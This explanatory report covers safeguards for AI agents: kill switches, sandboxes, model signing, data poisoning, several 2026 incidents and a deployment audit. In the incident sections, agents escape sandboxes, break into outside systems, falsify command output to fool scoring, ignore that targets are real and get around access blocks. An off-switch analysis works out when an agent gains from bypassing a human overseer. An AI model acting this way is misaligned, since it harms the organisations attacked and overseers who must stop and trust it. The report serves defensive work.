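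An AI bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, such as its data sets, its parent model and the software libraries around it. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for ordinary software, now cover AI too. If a data set turns out to contain malicious text, the bank can search its bills of materials to find every agent whose model used it. But a supplier can leave things out, and Sharif notes in a draft proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two formats do not verify the lineage they describe.

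| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Who signed the files, and that they have not changed since | How the developer made the model | In use at NVIDIA and IBM; tools still young |
| SLSA attestation | Which system built the model, from which inputs | Whether the inputs were any good | Well developed for software, less so for models |
| AI bill of materials | Data sets, parent models and libraries | Whether the list is complete and true | Formats exist; no built-in proof |

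OpenSSF and CoSAI want to combine these records. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training data sources, model versions and compliance details to the OMS signature. OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026 described extending OMS to data sets and agents' workflows. For now, a bank that wants all three records will probably have to ask its supplier for each one separately.

### Keeping and revoking keys

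The bank needs its own signing key because it will approve models, change them and move them between servers. Anyone who obtains that key can make a malicious model look approved. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. OMS works with such devices. The bank should require two people to authorise each signature on a live model and use a different key for experiments. The payment agent and the server that runs it need only the public key.

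If the server fetches the developer's public key from the same site as the model, an intruder there can replace both. The bank should get the key, or the name of the account that signs, through a separate route such as the contract, and store it where only a few administrators can change it. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives customers the fingerprints and email identity to look for when they check a Granite model.

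Revoking a signature is harder than making one, because a revoked signature still passes the mathematical check. If a thief steals the signing key, the bank must reject every signature the thief could have made but still accept the legitimate ones made earlier. An ordinary signature doesn't prove when it was made, but an entry in Sigstore's log does, so the bank can tell which signatures predate the theft.

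If a model is bad but its signing key is secure, the signature is still genuine. It remains so after a Sigstore certificate expires, because the log shows that the certificate was valid when the developer signed the model. The bank therefore has to withdraw approval of that model's hash on all its servers, which is a one-line change if it keeps a central list of approved hashes.

Withdrawing approval stops a server from loading the model again but does not stop a copy that is already running. That copy could keep running for months until the next restart, so the bank should use the kill switch at the same time. It should also rehearse the withdrawal with a harmless test model and check that no server loads it, including those in the backup region. A server that keeps a saved list of approved hashes would fail this test.

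Staff will sometimes want to override a refusal, for example when wage payments are waiting at 3 a.m. The bank can reduce the temptation by keeping a second verified copy of the approved model on different storage. If it allows overrides at all, it should require two people for each one and limit it to an hour, during which the agent may only prepare corrections for clerks to release.

### Fine-tuned and compressed models

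Any change to the weights produces files that the developer never signed. The bank might fine-tune the model (train it further) on 50,000 past payment repairs. CoSAI tells whoever makes such a change to sign the result as a new model. The bank's signed record should give the hash of the original model's file list, the hash of the 50,000 repairs, the training program and settings, and the hash of the new file list. If the developer later withdraws the original model, the bank can use these records to find every model built from it.

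One common kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and saves the changes in a small extra file, called an adapter, which the server combines with the weights at start-up. The check of the developer's signature on the original weights still passes, even though the model behaves differently. The bank's own list must therefore include the adapter, and the server should reject any adapter that isn't on it.

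Compression, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. At four bits per weight, the 140 GB model shrinks to about 35 GB. The company or volunteer who compresses a popular model is usually not its developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature from that person isn't enough, because it shows who made the compressed copy, but a dishonest person can validly sign a copy they have tampered with.

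A buyer could settle the matter by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Programmers already check ordinary software in a similar way. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, produce identical files when rebuilt. Repeating a large model's training would cost far too much, but compressing the model again is much cheaper.

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded compressed models on Hugging Face, and none came with a complete record of how to repeat the compression. The original weights and the other data were available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a record of the software environment, including the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler's settings affect how the processor rounds certain calculations, and a tiny difference in rounding can change the values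 in the compressed file.

This gap can be fixed. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce two compressed files from each of four of these model collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight files. When they added the compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard server. In a separate test, two different types of processor produced identical files for every format with one compiler setting, with no measurable loss of quality.

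Many compression methods also use a calibration file, which identifies the weights that matter most on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, it came out slightly different, and 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model changed. Whoever compresses a model therefore has to keep and publish the calibration file itself.

The bank's best option is to compress the model in-house, starting from the files the developer signed. It should record the version of the compression program, the compiler setting, the precision of each part and the hash of the calibration file. A second engineer can then repeat the work on another machine and compare the hashes of the two compressed models before the bank signs.

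Repeating the compression does not catch every attack. Researchers have shown that an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full size and badly once compressed. Every hash still matches, because nobody has tampered with the compression. The bank should run its acceptance tests on the compressed copy that will repair payments, since good results from the original may not carry over.

### Models that stay with the provider

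The grid operator has no model files to hash, and neither would a bank that rented its model. Every available substitute requires the operator to trust someone else.

The simplest assurance is a statement from the provider. The contract can require the provider to say which model it is running, to sign that model internally, and to give notice before changing it. If the provider breaks these terms, the operator may have a legal claim but may never learn of the breach.

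Many providers also offer fixed version names, often with a date, so that customers can stay on one version when a newer one becomes the default. The grid operator should always request a fixed name and have the assistant's software reject any answer that carries a different name. This would catch a substitution that the provider discloses, such as a switch to an older model during an outage. But the name is only text sent by the provider's server, so it doesn't prove which model produced the answer. Sharif says that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version.

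The operator can look for changes in behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Of 31 services, 11 gave measurably different answers. The companies may have compressed the models or changed them in other ways for speed, without any bad intent, but customers had not received quite the model they might have expected. The grid operator has no published weights to compare with, but it can save the assistant's answers to a few hundred past situations during acceptance testing and repeat the questions every night. A clear shift in the answers means something has changed, though the test would probably miss a change that affects only rare situations.

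Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The grid operator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the value it expects. If the software also hashes the model's weights and includes that hash in the signed result, the operator can confirm which model is running without seeing the weights.

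*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype intended to help regulators monitor a company's AI agents. It runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip, records the hash of the model's weights, and keeps a signed history of the agent's actions. Attestation slowed the system by less than 1%, so speed is not a good reason for a provider to refuse it.

The operator still has to trust the chip manufacturers and the design of the sealed area. It also needs a source for the correct hash. If the provider supplies both the hash and the model, attestation shows only that the model is the one the provider named. An independent tester could examine the model on the provider's premises and sign a statement linking the hash to the test results. The operator would then have to trust the tester as well, but would no longer depend entirely on the provider's word.

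Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, but a provider's staff can usually reach its own servers. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign these measurements. An attacker with such a key could forge a report. Attestation therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a careless update, but much less against a determined insider in the data centre. The provider's staff have fewer opportunities if an independent company runs the machines.

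The grid operator can reasonably combine fixed names, nightly questions and a duty to give notice, and add attestation if its provider offers it. The human controller's check on each switching proposal matters more here because the operator cannot verify the model's files.

### Poisoned training data

A model can be harmful before anyone signs it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that a developer later uses for training. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and random words. The researchers wanted the models to work normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

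About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Success in this experiment depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share, which would make large models harder to poison. Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, but an attacker still has to get them into a developer's training data.

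The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make the bank's agent pay a criminal. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. A model that redirects payments only when it sees a certain phrase would have to learn something more complicated, and nobody knows how many documents that would take. The largest model in the study was also less than a fifth the size of the bank's.

Still, a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned text would sign the model, and it would pass every check at the bank. A build attestation would accurately record the hash of the poisoned data set. If somebody later found the 250 documents, developers could use these records to identify the affected models and tell customers such as the bank. Without the records, they might have to search through old training data or test every model for a trigger they might not know.

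### Requirements to sign models

Few official texts call for signed models, and the main binding rules for banks and grid companies don't require them by name. DORA and the EU AI Act impose only general duties to protect integrity, and the NERC rule on verifying new software applies to a model only if a grid company installs it on its own control systems. Neither the supplier-risk advice in the Reserve Bank of India's draft nor the supply-chain advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners calls for signed weights.

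Voluntary standards come closer to requiring signed models. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, tells developers to release hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can verify the components. If a hash is unsigned, the recipient still has to find a trustworthy copy of it. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. In the United States, NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components. Neither the UK code nor the NIST guidance obliges a bank to refuse an unsigned model.

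No widely used public procurement rule seems to fill the gap, so an operator has to write the requirement into its own contracts. The bank can ask its supplier for an OMS signature over every file in the release, a build attestation, a bill of materials, and a phone call within 24 hours if someone steals the signing key or the supplier withdraws the model. The grid operator can ask for fixed version names, 30 days' notice of any change, and the right to test the new version before the supplier retires the old one.

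## What the three measures can and cannot do against a capable system

A supplier can agree to all those contract terms and still deliver a model that does something nobody wanted. A kill switch protects the bank from such a model only if someone notices the fault in time and the agent hasn't already spread to other systems or interfered with the switch or its alarms. A sandbox works only if its boundary covers every route out and has no flaw the agent can find. A signature is reassuring only if the model was safe when the bank approved it.

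These assumptions are reasonable for a simple program. A script that swaps digits will not look for a way around the gateway, but a capable agent may try another route when the first one fails. Four incidents in 2026 tested the assumptions. All happened while a developer or a government institute was evaluating models, mostly for hacking ability, so they don't show how a payment agent behaves in ordinary use.

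### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that accompany OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, did not cover these tests.

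On 8 July agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the shared service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

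METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should not have been able to communicate with each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most went ahead anyway. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

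Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, after the company's staff had detected it. OpenAI raised an alarm on 19 July over unusual activity in its own network, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

Staff could have acted sooner. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet.

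### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The tests simulated break-ins at invented companies, in an environment provided by the outside testing company Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The filters and misuse monitoring that protect Anthropic's public models were off, but the models still had their safety training.

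The agents used only basic methods. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its written reasoning, the model eventually identified the company's systems as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the hosting site automatically removed it. The third model, an internal research version, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

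The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The volunteer who maintained the project refused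 the code.

The sandbox was intact and no agent tried to break out of it, but it had an open route to the internet. The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute acknowledges that dedicated live monitoring of the test could have alerted staff sooner.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is a poor estimate of how often such models misbehave. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules.

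### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine was blocked from some information on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that this happened during an internal evaluation and that the agent also wrote files to a government server. The agent needed internet access for its research, but it is not publicly clear which of OpenAI's other safeguards were off.

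OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Nobody noticed the breach for almost eight weeks, until OpenAI discovered it on 11 August during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

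### Noticing, stopping and cleaning up

A kill switch would have been of little use in most of these cases, because people noticed the problem so late.

| Incident | How the tester found out | First unsanctioned act to discovery | Discovery to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Security alarm | 11 days, counting from 8 July | About a day for the tests, 10 days for the last version of the model |
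| Anthropic | Review of old records | About three months for the earliest | Runs already over |
| UK institute | Security alarm | Three days | About an hour |
| Medicare portal | Review of old records | 54 days | Not reported |

The UK institute was the quickest, but it took three days, and in that time the bank's payment agent would release about $260 million. Reviewing the records later would not replace an alarm that sounds within a minute.

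An alarm also has to lead to a decision. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and the dates support this. On 27 June the alarm worked, but the people who received it let the test continue. On 5 July they stopped the agents, but the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' messages, so they restarted the tests without understanding what had happened. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but catching this incident is an easy test because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from it.

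Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator control. The UK institute's agents also reused accounts that an earlier agent had created. After any stop, the bank should search for files, accounts and credentials that the agent created, and remove them before restarting. Deleting the agent's temporary storage after every payment makes this easier.

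The records themselves may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified the output of some commands in 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. These were small trials meant to fool the test's scoring, and METR saw no sign that agents intended to deceive people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Either way, an alarm should rely on records that the agent cannot reach, which for the bank means the payment system's own count of releases.

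### The signature would have been valid

Checking signatures would not have prevented any of the four incidents, because the testers were running the models they intended to run and nobody had replaced the weights.

The problem with the unreleased OpenAI model developed during training, before anyone could have signed it. When OpenAI later examined one of the model's training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as the run went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. A signature added at the end of that run would still have been valid, as it would be for a model trained on poisoned data.

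The same weights can also behave very differently depending on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. These were early experiments by the company that makes the product, so the exact figure may not be reliable. But they suggest that the bank should approve, sign and acceptance-test the whole set-up, including the agent's instructions and runtime. A good test result for the weights alone may not apply once somebody edits the instructions.

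### Misconfiguration or capability?

Many of the failures were ordinary. Anthropic describes its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how well the model's behaviour matches people's intentions. Anthropic's models used access they had been told they did not have. The UK institute had allowed access on purpose. Even at OpenAI, agents shared one login to the package service, and on 19 July they exploited an already public flaw in a server's operating system. Better settings, timely software updates and a quicker response would have prevented much of the damage.

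This view also suits the developers somewhat, because it implies that they can fix the problem with better engineering. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm with no such stake, makes a more modest point in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, which is that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is real.

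The Hugging Face case is harder to explain as a mistake in the settings. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and agents escaped by combining flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about, so no list of recommended settings could have covered them. When responders closed one route, agents found another within about a day of the restart.

The number of attempts matters as well. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents work independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If the agents can exchange messages, that one can share its method with the rest. A boundary that has held in 100 trials may therefore fail in a large deployment, even if it is no weaker than before.

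More capable models also make old mistakes more dangerous. The UK institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. A stronger agent can use a forgotten connection that a weaker one would have ignored. The two explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The evidence does not show how often a well-configured sandbox fails. Of the four incidents, only the Hugging Face attack clearly involved agents breaking out of a boundary meant to contain them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, but a count of cases alone does not show how often such failures occur. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one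 in 23,500, covers only one kind of failure in one company's tests.

An operator should still fix the settings first but also plan for the boundary to fail. The bank's agent has only four narrow tools, so it has far less to exploit than the agents in a hacking test. But like those agents, it lacks the provider's filters and monitors, because the bank runs its own copy of the model and must supply any filters and monitors itself. The grid operator's hosted assistant normally has the provider's protections.

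### The off-switch game

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. If a boundary can fail, it matters whether the agent has any incentive to get past it.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed when an AI system would benefit from leaving its off switch enabled. In their game, the system's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the system off.

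Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices compare as follows:

- Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Deferring to a human who knows which case applies is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The system gains 4 by deferring, which is the expected harm the human prevents. If it were certain the action was good, both choices would be worth 10 and deferring would gain it nothing. Its incentive to accept the switch comes from its doubt about its own judgement.

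If the human overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the proposed action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 20% that is 4, still better than acting alone, but at 40% it is 2, the same as acting alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, deferring is better only if the human's error rate is lower than the system's estimate of the chance that its own action is wrong. A system that estimates a 99% chance of being right would expect 9.8 from acting alone, but only 9.7 from deferring to a clerk who errs 2% of the time. It would have a reason to bypass the clerk even if it shared the bank's aims, and its 99% estimate could be badly wrong.

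The agents in ExploitGym were in a different position because their training had rewarded success at tasks. Suppose passing a task scores 1 and giving up scores 0. Then even a 1% chance of passing by breaking the rules scores better on average than stopping. If correctly reporting an impossible task scored 0.5, breaking the rules would have to work more than half the time to be worthwhile. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The bank can do the same when it fine-tunes the payment agent, by rewarding the agent for passing doubtful payments to a clerk as it would for completing a task.

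In controlled experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown when it would have prevented them from finishing a task. The game helps explain why this can happen, but designers cannot use it to predict whether a particular agent will resist, because language models do not necessarily weigh expected values. They can use it to spot bad incentives, but should still put the switch where the agent cannot reach it.

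### Why layers do not simply multiply

Because each safeguard has weaknesses, organizations usually use several. Suppose the bank has three, and each fails in 10% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of emergencies (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator account. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. It would occur in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of emergencies. Each safeguard would also fail independently in 9% of emergencies, and all three would do so at once in 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%. In total, the bank would lose all its protection in about 1.1% of emergencies, or 11 in 1,000 instead of one.

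Once the bank has a few layers, making them less likely to fail together reduces the risk more than adding another. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only lower the total from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving the share of failures that have a common cause would lower it to about 0.6%.

OpenAI's shared package service was a common cause of this kind. It gave the agents a way to communicate, a route to the internet and a place to leave stolen keys. Testing without the usual safeguards was another, because it removed the filters, the automatic reviews and the product's instructions together. Containment then depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

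The calculation treats the shared tenth as fixed, as it might be for faulty valves. But a capable agent or an attacker can search for the shared weakness, which makes the real figure higher and hard to estimate. OpenAI's report recommends overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, with extra protection for the control systems themselves. The bank can start by taking one fault at a time and listing everything that fault would disable.

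| Shared cause | What it could disable together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the tool gateway | Payment rules, the first step of the kill switch, the log of refusals | The payment system enforces its own limit and can reject the gateway's login |
| One stolen administrator account | Network limits, the kill switch, the list of approved models | Different accounts, held by different people |
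| The same model acting as agent and monitor | The agent's judgement and the alarm | Simple counts that use no AI |
| Relaxed controls during a test or backlog | Any safeguard the bank relaxes | A second person's approval and a time limit for each one |

The first row matters most, because the gateway is the best place both to stop the agent and to confine it. If the payment system can shut out the gateway, the bank still has a working kill switch when the gateway fails.

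### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later take down the download page or withdraw the licence, but they have no technical means of disabling copies people already have. A 140 GB model fits on a portable drive. The filters and monitors that surround a hosted model do not come with the files, and someone with the right skills can undo much of the model's safety training by training it further. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this, as its sponsor has acknowledged.

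OpenAI expects open models to soon match the capabilities seen in the Hugging Face attack. It competes with the companies that release them, so it has an interest in presenting them as dangerous. But the bank has reason to prepare even if OpenAI is wrong about the date.

Having the weights is mostly an advantage for the bank's own agent, because an order like the one in June would not stop the bank's copy. But the bank has to supply its own filters and monitoring, and it has to watch for the developer's warnings, since the developer may not know the bank uses the model.

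Open models can also help defenders. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, in which the agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. The company's investigators used open models, chiefly GLM-5.2, to decode most of the material the agents had encrypted. A victim can run such a model on its own computers, without sending sensitive evidence to another company.

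None of the three measures on the payment agent would stop a criminal's agent from attacking the bank from outside. The bank could block the connections and accounts the attacking agent was using. If that agent ran on rented servers, the bank could also ask the cloud host to shut them down, but a copy on the criminal's own computers would keep running.

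## Auditing a finished deployment

An auditor who visits the grid operator does not have to prove that its control-room assistant is safe, which nobody could do in a week. She has to decide whether the operator can stop the assistant, confine it and check which model it uses. No law requires all three, so she starts from the operator's own written baseline, which is specific enough to test:

- After a stop, no new switching proposals reach anyone, and the last forecast stays on the screen with its age.
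- The assistant's server receives measurements over a one-way link and connects to one outside address, the provider's.
- The assistant accepts answers only from the approved version of the hosted model, and the fallback forecasting program loads only files that its maker signed.

### The inventory entry

The operator keeps an inventory of its AI systems. The assistant's entry reads as follows.

| Item | Entry |
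|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecasts load and proposes switching actions; controllers decide |
| Owner | Head of the control room |
| Model | Hosted by the provider, at a fixed version |
| Access keys | One |
| Data in | Loads, line temperatures and switch positions |
| Connections out | The provider's model service |
| Scheduled jobs | None |
| Stop | A button at every desk clears all proposals; an engineer then cancels the key |
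| Fallback | Signed forecasting program on the operator's own server |
| Last drill | Passed in January |

These are the operator's claims, so the auditor compares them with records that other people keep for other reasons. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends a similar step for companies that develop models, in which auditors compare the list of models with training logs and deployment records. The grid operator doesn't train models, so the auditor checks its inventory against the provider's monthly invoice. The invoice lists charges for two access keys, but the inventory has only one.

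### Three kinds of evidence

The auditor asks for documents showing that a control exists, a test showing that it worked on the day, and records showing that it keeps working. The records have to cover months, including months when no auditor was expected.

| Measure | It exists | It worked on the day | It keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Written procedure, names for every shift | A stop that the auditor watches | Records of every drill and real stop |
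| Confinement | Network diagram, firewall rules | Attempts to reach forbidden addresses | 90 days of firewall logs |
| Checking the model | Contract, signed file list | An altered file, on a test copy | A logged check for every start, nightly test questions |

She also picks 40 switching proposals from the past six months. Gong and colleagues distinguish between evidence from before an action, which explains why a system allowed it, and evidence from afterwards, which establishes what happened. For each proposal, the auditor traces the measurements behind it, the controller's decision and the final position of the switch. All 40 are in order. In the training simulator, she mixes three dangerous proposals with 17 sound ones, and the controller on duty rejects all three.

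This is good evidence about proposals that went through the assistant, but Gong and colleagues warn that complete records of a system's own decisions do not prove that nothing happened outside it. The second key on the invoice could belong to something outside the system.

### The job that kept running

On a calm morning, with the fallback program supplying forecasts, the auditor asks a controller to stop the assistant. The controller presses the button at 10:00. The proposals disappear from every screen within three seconds, and the last forecast stays up, marked with its age. An engineer has cancelled the key by 10:04. The operator ends its own drills at about this point and has recorded four passes in the past year.

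At noon, the auditor asks the provider for its record of requests from the operator's account. The record contains two requests made after the stop, at 10:15 and 11:15, both with the second key. An engineer traces them to a scheduled job that a colleague wrote during the assistant's trial and nobody added to the inventory. The job requests new switching proposals every hour and emails them to the maintenance planning desk.

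The four drills missed it because each ran for the first ten minutes of an hour, and the job runs at quarter past. If they had begun at random times, with someone watching the provider's record, the four together would still have had only about an even chance of catching it, because each ten-minute drill has a one-in-six chance of overlapping with an hourly job.

The auditor rates this fault as high. If controllers stopped the assistant because it had the wrong picture of the network, maintenance planners would keep receiving proposals based on that picture, with no warning. A controller would still have to do any switching, and the control system's fixed rules should block the worst actions, so the job is unlikely to kill anyone by itself. But the stop does not do what the controllers believe it does. The operator should cancel the second key, send the job's requests through the assistant's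 own software so that one stop halts both, and run future drills for at least a day.

### The connection nobody had listed

The network diagram shows one outside address, but the firewall log for the past 90 days shows two. Each night at 2 a.m. the assistant's server sends about 40 megabytes to the company that installed it. The firewall rule that allows this dates from the week of installation, 11 months ago. It is labelled "temporary" but has no expiry date.

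The data is encrypted on its way out, so the auditor asks an engineer to save one night's batch before the server sends it. The batch contains error reports with the assistant's recent inputs attached, including line loads and switch positions. An attacker could use these to work out where the power network is weakest. The installer's support software can also accept commands over the same connection, so anyone who broke into the installer's systems could reach the assistant's server and alter the proposals that controllers see. The one-way link would keep the attacker out of the control network, though.

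This fault is also high severity, and the operator can close the connection the same day. Finding out what data has already left will be harder, because the operator deletes firewall logs after 90 days and has no record of the first eight months. The two faults also make each other worse. The scheduled job kept its key on the same server, so an intruder could have copied it and used the operator's account from anywhere, even after the operator cancelled the assistant's own key.

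### The signature that nobody checked again

The hosted model stays on the provider's servers, so the auditor can't check its signature and tests the substitute safeguards instead. On a test copy, she changes the version name that the assistant expects, and the software rejects the provider's answers, as it should. The test questions have run every night without a gap. She accepts these safeguards as adequate, although she has only the provider's word that the version name matches the model in use.

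The fallback program is different because its files are on the operator's own server. The installation record from last April shows a valid signature. The program has started 23 times since then, after updates and power tests. A signature check at each start would have left 23 more log entries, but the log has none. The auditor changes one number in the model file on a test copy of the program and restarts it. The program loads the altered file and produces a forecast.

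An auditor who looked only for a signature check before installation would have passed this deployment. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance asks developers to sign and validate models "prior to deployment", and the operator did this once, in April. But the Alliance also tells auditors to look for ways of detecting unauthorised changes later, which might have exposed the gap.

The auditor rates the fault as medium. She finds that the live files match the maker's signed list, so nobody has tampered with them, and an attacker would need access to a well-protected server to do so. But when the assistant is off, controllers depend on this program and have no other forecast to compare it with. The operator has 30 days to add a check of the files at every start, and an engineer will compare them by hand each week until then.

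### The verdict

| Fault | What looked fine | What revealed it | Severity | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job survives the stop | Four drills marked as passed | Provider's record of requests | High | Before proposals resume |
| Unlisted support connection | Network diagram | Firewall log | High | Same day |
| Signature checked only at installation | Valid installation record | No checks at 23 later starts | Medium | 30 days |

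The operator failed part of every measure, so the verdict is that it does not meet its baseline. A manager reading only the first line would take the more lenient "met, with exceptions" as a pass. The forecast can stay in use, but the switching proposals must stay off until the auditor has repeated the stop and checked the firewall. Until then, controllers will plan their own switching.

A successful retest will show only that the repairs worked that day, so the auditor will report the baseline as met on that date. She will ask for two more quarters of drill records and start-up logs before she reports that the controls keep working. Her report also lists what she could not check: she did not visit the provider's data centre, she relied on the provider's record of requests, and nobody can reconstruct the missing firewall logs.

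### Who may audit

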